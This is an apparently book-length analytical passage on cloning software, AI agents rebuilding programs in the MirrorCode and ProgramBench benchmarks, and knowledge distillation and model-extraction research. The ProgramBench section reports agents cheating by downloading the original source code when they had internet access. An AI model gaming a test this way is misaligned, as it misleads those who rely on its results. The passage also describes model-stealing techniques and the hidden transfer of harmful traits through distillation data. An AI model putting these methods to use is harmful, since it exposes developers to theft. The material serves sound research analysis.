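Clones have mostly succeeded as replacements when somebody could list the programs that had to run, as Compaq could with the software on sale in 1982. They have also let different companies' machines work together. Red Hat's list of the firms that Allison warned shows how many had built their own file sharing to work with Windows. Neither use requires knowing why the original behaves as it does.

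A clone's developers can also become unusually good critics of the original's design, which suggests they do more than imitate it. Metzmacher had to write both the client and server sides of the protocol for Samba, and repairing them forced him to ask what each message was for. He then had to test his idea on a real Windows server, because a fault in Samba didn't prove that Microsoft's code had the same fault.

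Working on a clone has been much less help in finding rare triggers. The slash in a channel name went unnoticed for seven years in a program whose source code anyone could read, and a comparable trigger inside Windows would be harder still for an outsider to find. Working on a clone also doesn't reveal why the original behaves as it does. Wine's developers could establish that Windows ran the function named in a metafile, but they didn't learn until Toulouse explained it that the function was older than the file format. He also revealed that Windows 98 and its relatives had an extra step that skipped the command unless the user was printing, which made the same code much less dangerous there.

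A clone's developers also can't learn from the current version of the original system what the next one will do. In the phone call of September 2020, Microsoft told Lockyer and Bartlett that from February 2021 Windows would refuse unprotected Netlogon connections from every account unless an administrator had made an exception. They could not have learned that date by testing the servers then on sale.

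## How well can AI agents rebuild a program by running it?

Samba's developers needed years to work out which requests to send a Windows server. In 2026 researchers began measuring how well AI agents do the same kind of work. An agent is a language model that can type commands, read the results and choose its next step without a person's help. The best agents have rebuilt programs that would probably take a programmer weeks. How closely their work resembles that of Samba's developers depends on what the agents receive along with the program and how much of the program they memorized in training.

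### MirrorCode and the gotree result

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a set of 25 programs for agents to rebuild. Epoch AI, a research institute, developed it with METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and published it in June 2026. All the programs run from a command line, which means that the user types a command with some options and the program prints its answer as text. They include Unix utilities, compression and encryption tools, and interpreters for programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the agent works under these conditions:

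- It can run the original with any options and see the output, but it has no permission to read the file, so it can't disassemble it.
- It has the documentation and some example tests, and can check its own program against those tests as often as it likes.
- It has no internet access and never sees the source code.
- For scoring, its program runs in a separate place that doesn't contain the original. The output must match the original's exactly, both on the example tests and on held-out tests.

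On average, 34 percent of a program's tests are held out so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answer to every example. If the original prints "3 trees read" and the clone adds a full stop, the clone fails that test. A task counts as solved only if the clone passes every test.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one rare case in a little-used command for editing dates. The task still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect. Epoch estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody has timed a person doing it, but even two 40-hour weeks would be nearly six times as long as the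 agent took.

If gotree had the average share of held-out tests, it had about 680. Even if the one failure was among them, the clone probably gives wrong answers on at most about 0.7 percent of similar inputs (95 percent confidence, by the method used earlier for random tests). The visible tests can't support this calculation, because the agent could keep changing its program until it passed them. The held-out tests also aren't a random sample of biologists' daily work, so the error rate in a laboratory could be higher or lower.

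The MirrorCode paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that at least one attempt passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and that the best attempt passed over 99 percent of tests for four more. Gotree must be one of those four. These figures pool every model's attempts. Individually, Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of the programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 44 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

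The agents did worst on ruff, which checks and tidies Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the benchmark's "large" group, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt, so "successfully" seems to include near-perfect attempts, which may explain the difference.

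Lines of code are a poor guide to difficulty here. The program qsv_select is listed at 87,000 lines, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a data file. The count presumably covers the larger toolkit that qsv_select comes from.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that most of the tasks break down into many small, standard functions with little overall structure, which suits language models perfectly. That fairly describes a toolkit with 40 separate commands, but it fits an interpreter or a configuration language less well, because one part of the program has to process what another part produced. The reader is also right that the 56 percent figure is raised by the easy programs, since every model reliably rebuilt the small ones. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, in two programming languages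 each. It allows an agent seven days per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with the figures above.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight times as many programs and gave them less help. The benchmark, developed mainly at Meta and published in May 2026, has 200 open-source programs. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of about 8,600, and include the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter, and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. The agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, but no tests.

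Yang and colleagues had another agent prepare the tests:

1. The agent compiles the program from its public source code.
2. It reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, and writes tests of the program's outward behavior. It measures which lines of the program have run so far and writes more tests to reach the others.
3. A checking tool flags weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program didn't crash, and the agent revises them.
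4. The system discards every test that the original doesn't pass each time, and every test that a dummy program passes.

The method, which Yang and colleagues call "agent-driven fuzzing", produced about 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program. Fuzzing usually means running a program on many varied inputs, but this agent could read the source code while choosing its inputs. One of its tests for the compression program zstd compresses some random data, confirms that zstd accepts the file as valid, overwrites one byte in the middle, and then checks that zstd reports the damage. A builder who only compressed files and decompressed them again would not learn how zstd responds to a damaged one.

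In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran an average of 79.7 percent of the original's lines of code. The share was much lower for some big programs, at 46.7 percent for FFmpeg and 13 percent for the documentation generator Doxygen. A clone could therefore pass every FFmpeg test without reproducing what more than half of FFmpeg's code does. Passing is weaker evidence of a match for these programs, though a failed test still proves that the clone differs from the original.

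The agent may only run the program as a user would. It may not use disassemblers or tools that record the program's requests to the operating system, though Wine's developers may use such recording tools on applications. As a deterrent, the instructions say that a record of any cheating will go on "an online wall of shame". In early trials with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project a program came from and downloaded its source code. A panel of nine language models later judged that, with internet access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36 percent of the tasks and two other models on about 20 percent. The judges often disagreed about whether reading the code of a library that the program used was cheating. ReactOS's developers had argued over similar borderline cases. Yang and colleagues settled the question in their tests by cutting off internet access.

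At launch, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests for six programs, or 3 percent of the total. All the models did better on small utilities, and none came close to rebuilding FFmpeg or PHP.

### What the later scores mean

The zero result lasted less than a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved a program at two effort settings, writing the clone in C at one and in Python at the other.

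Later figures are easy to misread because people report more than one score. An unofficial version of the benchmark on Harbor, a platform for running such tests, calculates three: the average share of tests passed, the share of programs that pass every test, and the share that pass at least 95 percent. The last two can differ widely, because a clone that fails one of 770 tests counts toward the 95 percent score but not toward the score that requires passing every test.

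Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of test results for an Anthropic model released in September, lists a score of 7.00 percent with a margin of 1.81, third among 66 models. The test appears to be ProgramBench, because solving 14 of its 200 programs gives exactly that score and standard error. If this is the strict score, the best agents went from solving no programs in May to solving at least 14 in September, and if it's the 95 percent score, they went from nearly matching six to nearly matching at least 14.

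The strict score also has a ceiling below 100 percent. According to the Harbor version's notes, the original programs average less than full marks, partly because some tests give inconsistent results, although the builders tried to remove such tests.

### What the documentation and the tests contribute

In May and June, Opus 4.7 solved more than half of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench. The two benchmarks use different programs and give the model different help.

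| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Example tests the agent can run | Yes | No |
| Limits at launch | 1 billion tokens (pieces of text) for most programs, and no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Example of the cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |

In 98.1 percent of the attempts on ProgramBench, the agent handed in its program voluntarily before reaching a limit, so the small budget probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The agent either thought it had finished or saw nothing more to try. On MirrorCode, an agent that thinks it has finished can run the example tests and find that, say, 40 of them fail. It then knows that it should keep going and which inputs to study. This feedback probably helps more than any answers the tests give away, but nobody has published an experiment that runs the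 same agents on the same programs with and without the tests.

The documentation also helps by listing the options an agent can try. Tridgell's scanner had to try 65,536 command numbers to find out which commands a Windows server accepted. An agent on ProgramBench can read the list, and when Yang and colleagues checked all 200 programs, they found no test that used an undocumented option. They argue that the agent can therefore discover any behavior the tests check, because it could have run the same command. It could have, but it would first have to think of that command. If the documentation says that `--width` sets the width of a table, the agent still has to think of trying zero, a negative width, and a width narrower than a single letter.

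MirrorCode's builders put more weight on fairness. According to Yang and colleagues, for an early version they chose programs whose documentation and behavior were closer to a specification than to a reverse-engineering puzzle. A high score on MirrorCode is therefore partly evidence that agents can write a large program from a good description. Compaq's programmer also worked this way, from a description prepared by a colleague.

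Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, suggests that very capable agents might copy whatever they interact with, and could build their own industrial base just from black-box access to ours. The evidence falls far short of showing this, because these programs came with manuals and the agents could run them thousands of times for almost nothing and without causing harm.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, before either benchmark came out, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler, a project he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families.

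Carlini's agents, unlike MirrorCode's, didn't have to match another program's output exactly. Two good compilers can turn the same C file into different instructions, and both are right if the resulting programs work. The agents could therefore rely on a public definition of C and large collections of existing compiler tests.

The kernel was harder because it's a single enormous job. When it failed to run, all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then used GCC, the standard free compiler, as a reference system:

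1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the bug isn't in the selected files.
3. If it fails, recompile some of the selected files with GCC and try again, until few enough remain to show where the bug is.

Tridgell's locktest used the same idea, removing blocks of operations until only the ones that mattered were left. Carlini's version also let each agent work on a different bug, but it depended on a trusted compiler whose output could be mixed freely with the new compiler's. Samba's developers had no equivalent, because they couldn't replace half of a Windows server with Samba to see which half was at fault.

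The compiler still fell well short of GCC. It needed GCC for a small part of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations were turned off. Carlini also reported that new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, a problem familiar to Wine's developers.

### Probing by agents and by people

The four models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely all used more commands for writing code than for anything else. Running or inspecting the original came second, from 22.6 percent of commands for Opus 4.7 to 34.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude models kept switching between the two. GPT-5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per program, so it probably spent four to six of them studying the original, and then wrote nearly all its code in one go. One command can run a program many times, so the number of inputs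 it tried is unknown, but this is still very little study for a program with perhaps 770 tests.

Tridgell did much of his work by writing programs that probed the original system automatically. The agents were well placed to do the same, because they had the original and their own clone on the same machine. An agent could generate 100,000 random inputs, run both programs on each, and collect every difference within minutes. The command counts don't show how often agents did this, but if they had done it thoroughly, so many probably wouldn't have stopped early with failing programs.

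The agents' task was also easier than Samba's because most command-line programs start afresh each time and keep nothing from earlier runs. The tester gets a reset before every input and rarely needs to worry about long sequences, which are what make a sealed machine so hard to identify. Databases and interactive programs are exceptions. A Windows domain controller, which keeps connections, locks and accounts for months, would be a much harder test, and neither benchmark includes anything like it.

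### What the rebuilt code looks like

Yang and colleagues compared the 207 clones that passed at least 75 percent of their tests with the 88 human-written originals.

| | Originals | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Median number of files | 15 | 3 |

Most clones had all or nearly all of their code in one or a few files, where people would have divided it into folders by purpose. The clones by four representative models had only 10 to 29 percent as many functions as the originals, and their functions were somewhat longer. Across all attempts, the agents chose Python most often, though none of the originals was written mainly in Python.

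The shorter code isn't necessarily better. A clone that fails a quarter of the tests may lack features, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C. The tests also didn't measure speed or memory use, so a clone could give the right answers far more slowly than the original. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Yang said that a model scoring 80 percent with single Python files would be a meaningful achievement, but that "we can ask more out of the models". The structure matters mainly to whoever has to change the program next. Wine's developers are still repairing code after 33 years, and a clone in one long file would be harder to maintain, at least for people.

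### How much the agents remembered

Unlike Phoenix's programmers, the agents in these experiments had very probably seen the original source code in training, since nearly all of it was public. Carlini called his compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it, but Claude had almost certainly been trained on GCC's code, as it had on chardet's. A good score could therefore come partly from memory rather than from testing the program.

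Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so detectable memorization was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epoch AI concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show how much memorization helped with the other programs. Measuring that would require programs of equal difficulty that differed only in whether the model had seen them.

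Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that a screen for matching text won't catch a model that remembers how a program works but not its wording, because two pieces of code can do the same thing while looking quite different. They measure this kind of memorization by comparing two versions of an open model, Olmo-3-32B, only one of which was trained on the code in question. Outside benchmark developers can't make this comparison with Claude or GPT, because only the models' makers could train the second version.

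Yang and colleagues tried a simpler check by making agents write in a different language from the original's. If the agents had mostly been reciting code, their scores should have fallen. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but each of the three GPT models improved by 4.2 percent, and the rest barely changed. The GPT models probably improved mainly because Python, which may suit them better, rose from 36 to 51 percent of the clones. The result is evidence against word-for-word recall as the main explanation, at least for the GPT models. It doesn't rule out remembered designs, which can survive a change of language, as Mozilla's did in Pilgrim's translation into Python.

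The failures at launch are better evidence on whether agents rebuild programs from memory. Few programs are likely to have appeared in training data more often than SQLite, PHP and FFmpeg. If a model could reproduce a large program from memory, these should have been among the easiest, but no agent came close to rebuilding FFmpeg or PHP. The question is still open for small utilities, because a model could plausibly have memorized an entire one.

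MirrorCode's three private programs don't settle the question either. Keeping them private stops developers from training on the benchmark's tests, but models may still have trained on the programs if they were already public. A cleaner experiment would use hidden tests, as both benchmarks do, on software whose source code had never left the company that wrote it, such as the Adobe programs that Brandon Thomas has been rebuilding with Claude.

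## What does distillation copy from a trained model?

An agent that rebuilds a program produces source code that anyone can read. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which serve as the specification. Whatever the student learns is spread over millions or billions of parameters, with no source code to read, so researchers have mostly had to compare the two models' behavior to find out what the student learned from the teacher.

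### A trained network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products in various combinations, applies a simple rule (often "replace anything below zero with zero") and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives one score for each possible answer. To train the network, a developer runs examples through it, measures how wrong the scores are, and has the computer shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this millions of times. No programmer chooses the weights, and no names or comments explain them. In a language model, the possible answers are the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next. The model picks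 one, adds it to the text and runs again.

### Learning from the wrong answers

The average of several separately trained networks' answers is usually better than any one network's answer, but running them all for millions of users takes a lot of computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had shown that a developer could compress such a group into a single network. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed a more general method and called it "distillation".

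Distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good network is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. That difference reflects something the network has learned about cars.

The scores from the last layer are called logits. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities q:

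qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the teacher's logits for the picture are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 71.8% | 21.6% | 6.5% |

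At temperature T = 1, the truck is about 400 times as likely as the carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. At T = 5, they are large enough to affect it.

Suppose an untrained student gives each class a probability of one-third. Training moves each score in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. With only the label as the target, the gaps are +0.67 for the BMW and −0.33 for both the truck and the carrot, so the student learns that the truck and the carrot are equally wrong. With the teacher's probabilities at T = 5, the gaps are +0.39 for the BMW, −0.12 for the truck and −0.27 for the carrot, so training lowers the carrot's score more than twice as much as the truck's.

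The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Run a set of examples through the teacher at a high temperature and record the probabilities p. These are the soft targets.
2. Run the same examples through the student at the same temperature and compute the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.
3. If the correct labels are available, compute a second cross-entropy between the label and the student's probabilities at T = 1.
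4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce T² × (soft loss) + w × (label loss), where w is small.
5. After training, set the student's temperature back to 1.

The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a higher temperature produces. The gradient of the soft loss with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and the difference between q and p also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. Without the correction, the soft targets' gradients would be about 400 times too small at T = 20.

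At very high temperatures, distillation reduces to matching the teacher's raw scores, or logits, as Caruana's group had done. Since exp(x) is close to 1 + x when x is small, qᵢ is close to (1 + zᵢ/T)/N, where N is the number of classes and the logits average zero. If v stands for the teacher's logits, the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ is then close to (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²). At lower temperatures, very negative logits have less influence on the student. This helps when the student is small, and with 30 units in each hidden layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

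Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, so distillation closed about nine-tenths of the gap. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they raised one parameter, its general bias toward answering "3", it correctly identified 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It could do this because some 8s and 5s look a little like a 3, and the soft targets record how much. The figure is slightly inflated because they chose the size of the adjustment using the test set, which contains 3s.

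### What the copier gets to see

Hinton and colleagues owned both networks, so they could read every probability, but someone copying a commercial language model usually sees only text. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 93 percent of the time and "Sydney" 6 percent. A copier who sees the probabilities learns both figures from one query, while a copier who sees one text answer would probably learn only "Canberra". Estimating the 6 percent to within one percentage point from text would take around 2,000 repeats of the question, and an answer with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in them.

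Reasoning text is the working a model writes before its final answer. For example, if a model is asked which day falls 100 days after a Tuesday, the answer is "Thursday", and the reasoning is that 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days, so the day is two after Tuesday. A student trained on the reasoning can imitate the division and use it again for 200 days, while a student trained only on the answer has to find the method itself.

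OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a student can also learn from a teacher's judgments. The teacher picks the better of two answers and gives reasons, and the student's developer uses this judgment as a reward in training.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be judged on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong. Suppose a teacher and a student each read 9,900 of 10,000 digits correctly. If they make the same 100 mistakes, fidelity is 100 percent. If they fail on entirely different digits, fidelity is 98 percent, though both are still 99 percent accurate. MirrorCode's scoring tests fidelity, because the clone's output has to match the original's whether or not the original is right.

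In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski and colleagues (2019) explain that a thief who wants a useful product needs accuracy. Someone studying a model to attack it needs fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too.

The researchers cut their own model's error rate by 10 percent by training it on the outputs of a model that had learned from a billion images. But they couldn't make a copy that agreed with the original on every input this way, and they traced the failure to training itself. Two runs on the same data end with different weights because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Even if a developer fixes both, graphics chips add numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the order matter. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (1 + 100,000,000)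 − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Millions of such differences build up into a different network. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copier had all the original's training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4 percent of the time.

Chance in training only partly explains why students differ from their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Samuel Stanton and colleagues tested whether students fail because they are too small. They gave the student the same design as the teacher, so it could match perfectly if it learned the teacher's weights. It still disagreed with the teacher surprisingly often, even on its training examples. They attributed this more to training than to the student's size, since training settled on decent weights but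 not the best available. Once they moved the student's starting weights past a certain point toward the teacher's, the match suddenly became almost perfect. They also found that students that matched their teachers more closely weren't always more accurate, so a developer who only wants a good model has little reason to pursue a closer match.

### Solving for the weights

Another approach treats the network as a set of equations. It works because of the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden units:

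f(x) = 4 × max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 5)

An outsider who tries x = 0 through 7 gets 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 12, 17, 22. The output is flat up to 2, then rises by 4 a step, and after 5 it rises by 5 a step. Each bend marks the point where a unit switches on, and the change in slope gives its weight. The outsider can then write down the formula and predict the output for x = 1,000,000 without testing anything beyond 7. This recovers the function but not necessarily the original numbers, because 2 × max(0, 2x − 4) behaves exactly like 4 × max(0, x − 2).

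Real networks have thousands of inputs, and the bends become surfaces that the copier has to locate one at a time. Jagielski and colleagues did this for a small network, and their copy agreed with the original on every test example. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov then used code-breaking techniques in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) to recover a digit-reading network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The outputs of the copy and the original differed by no more than about 3 parts in 100 million on any input, which is a much stronger guarantee than random tests can give. They could do this because they knew what kind of formula they were looking for, much as Chow's method works only for someone who knows a limit on the number of states.

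Nobody has done this to a large language model. The nearest result is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and a larger group recovered one layer. The last layer of such a model turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently. For example, if a model makes three scores from two internal numbers, h and k, as h, k and h + k, the third always equals the sum of the first two. An outsider who sees this pattern in every reply can infer that the model has only two internal numbers at that point. Carlini's group used this method at scale on two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found lists of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They then recovered the layer itself, up to an ambiguity like the one in the tiny network, for less than $20. They did not recover the many earlier layers,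 which do most of the computation.

### Style first, then ability

In early 2023 many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Hired raters judged the imitators competitive with ChatGPT. On tests with checkable answers, though, the imitators had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, which is easy to copy from a few thousand examples and impresses readers who don't check the facts.

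Gudibande and colleagues concluded that only far more imitation data or a more capable starting model could close the gap between student and teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used both when it distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, training them on about 800,000 examples that included R1's written reasoning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a demanding high-school contest, R1 scored about 80 percent and a student with 32 billion weights scored about 73 percent. The same starting model reached only about 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it without a teacher, by trial and error with rewards. Gudibande's result still fairly describes what happens when a weak model imitates short answers, but it no longer describes distillation in general, at least in mathematics, where examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check.

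OpenAI's study in November 2026 tested how much distillation of cybersecurity skills depends on the teacher's reasoning text. Its researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive security. The baseline student saw what ordinary users see, namely the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. Another student saw the teacher's exact reasoning. After this first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

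Both students then trained further by trial and error, and the result became less clear. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other did better with less. OpenAI takes this to suggest that hiding a model's reasoning can limit how much capability passes on. It may be right about large budgets, which matter most for hard attacks. But at smaller budgets the exact reasoning gave no lasting advantage, so keeping it secret is a partial defense at best. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping it secret.

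### A liking for owls

So far the student has learned things that were visible in the data, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could also pick up a trait that wasn't.

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and threw away every reply that contained anything other than numbers and separators.
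3. They trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favorite animal, in 50 different wordings.

With GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of "owl" answers rose from 12 percent to over 60 percent. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and had begun giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

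The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no effect on Alibaba's model Qwen. So the effect must come from the shared starting weights, not from a general code for "owl" in the lists that any model could learn.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at zero. The model's preference for owls is 2a + b, and its tendency to write a certain digit is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a twice as much as b, say to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. This raises its owl preference to 0.5 and its digit tendency to 0.3. The student also starts at zero and is trained only to match the digit tendency of 0.3. Both weights affect the digit equally, so both rise to 0.15, which raises the student's owl preference to 0.45. If a second student's owl preference is a − b instead,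 the same training leaves that preference at zero. In a real network, the starting weights determine which weights affect which outputs.

Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. They also demonstrated the effect with a network that reads digits. A student trained only to match some meaningless extra outputs on pictures of random noise could then read more than half of the test digits, provided it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

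Later work suggests that the effect is fragile in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each table of them. The correction's rank sets how complicated it can be. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000 numbers. The owl-like effects peaked at middling ranks and faded at low and high ones. When the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way, the effect disappeared.

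The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. For a teacher that loved wolves and Qwen as the student, the table lists the highest share of "wolf" answers at any rank from 2 to 256. Before training, Qwen answered "wolf" 8.9 percent of the time.

| Prompt during training | Prompt when asked | "Wolf" answers |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 50.4% |
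| "You are Qwen…" | None | 13.1% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |
| None | None | 19.9% |

The third row probably doesn't show partial transfer, because students trained with no prompt gave almost the same figure when asked under the ChatGPT prompt. Nief and colleagues also switched the correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and most of the effect remained for the animals they tried. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, it had very little effect. The student seems to have tied the trait to the name in its prompt.

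The title of their paper slightly overstates the result, because Cloud's digit network trained without LoRA and the proof doesn't need it either. Nief and colleagues couldn't test the GPT-4.1 results because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. They saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1, and a liking for dolphins never passed in Qwen. Their experiments show that a trait can pass this way in some open models under one set of conditions and disappear when someone changes a sentence in the prompt. A company that distills its own models into smaller ones has the shared starting weights that the effect needs, and can't rely on filtering the data to stop it.

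### The accusations of 2026

AI developers routinely distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, verdicts on answers for use as training rewards, and tactful replies to politically sensitive questions |
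| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, and vision; later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms that had seen the same behavior. It says it caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check the account records, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. The table counts exchanges, which don't measure how much a model gained. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1, so they could have mattered a great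 deal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under a fifth of the number of R1 examples and less than 1 percent of the table's total, which is evidence against Claude being the main source of DeepSeek's abilities.

In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also call the $5.6 million quoted as the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

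The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the dates don't fit. The twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so most of the models on the list can only have contributed to later versions. The accusation may still be true, but the agencies were careless with the part that outsiders can check, and they give no evidence for the claim that distillation is the core of the strategy.

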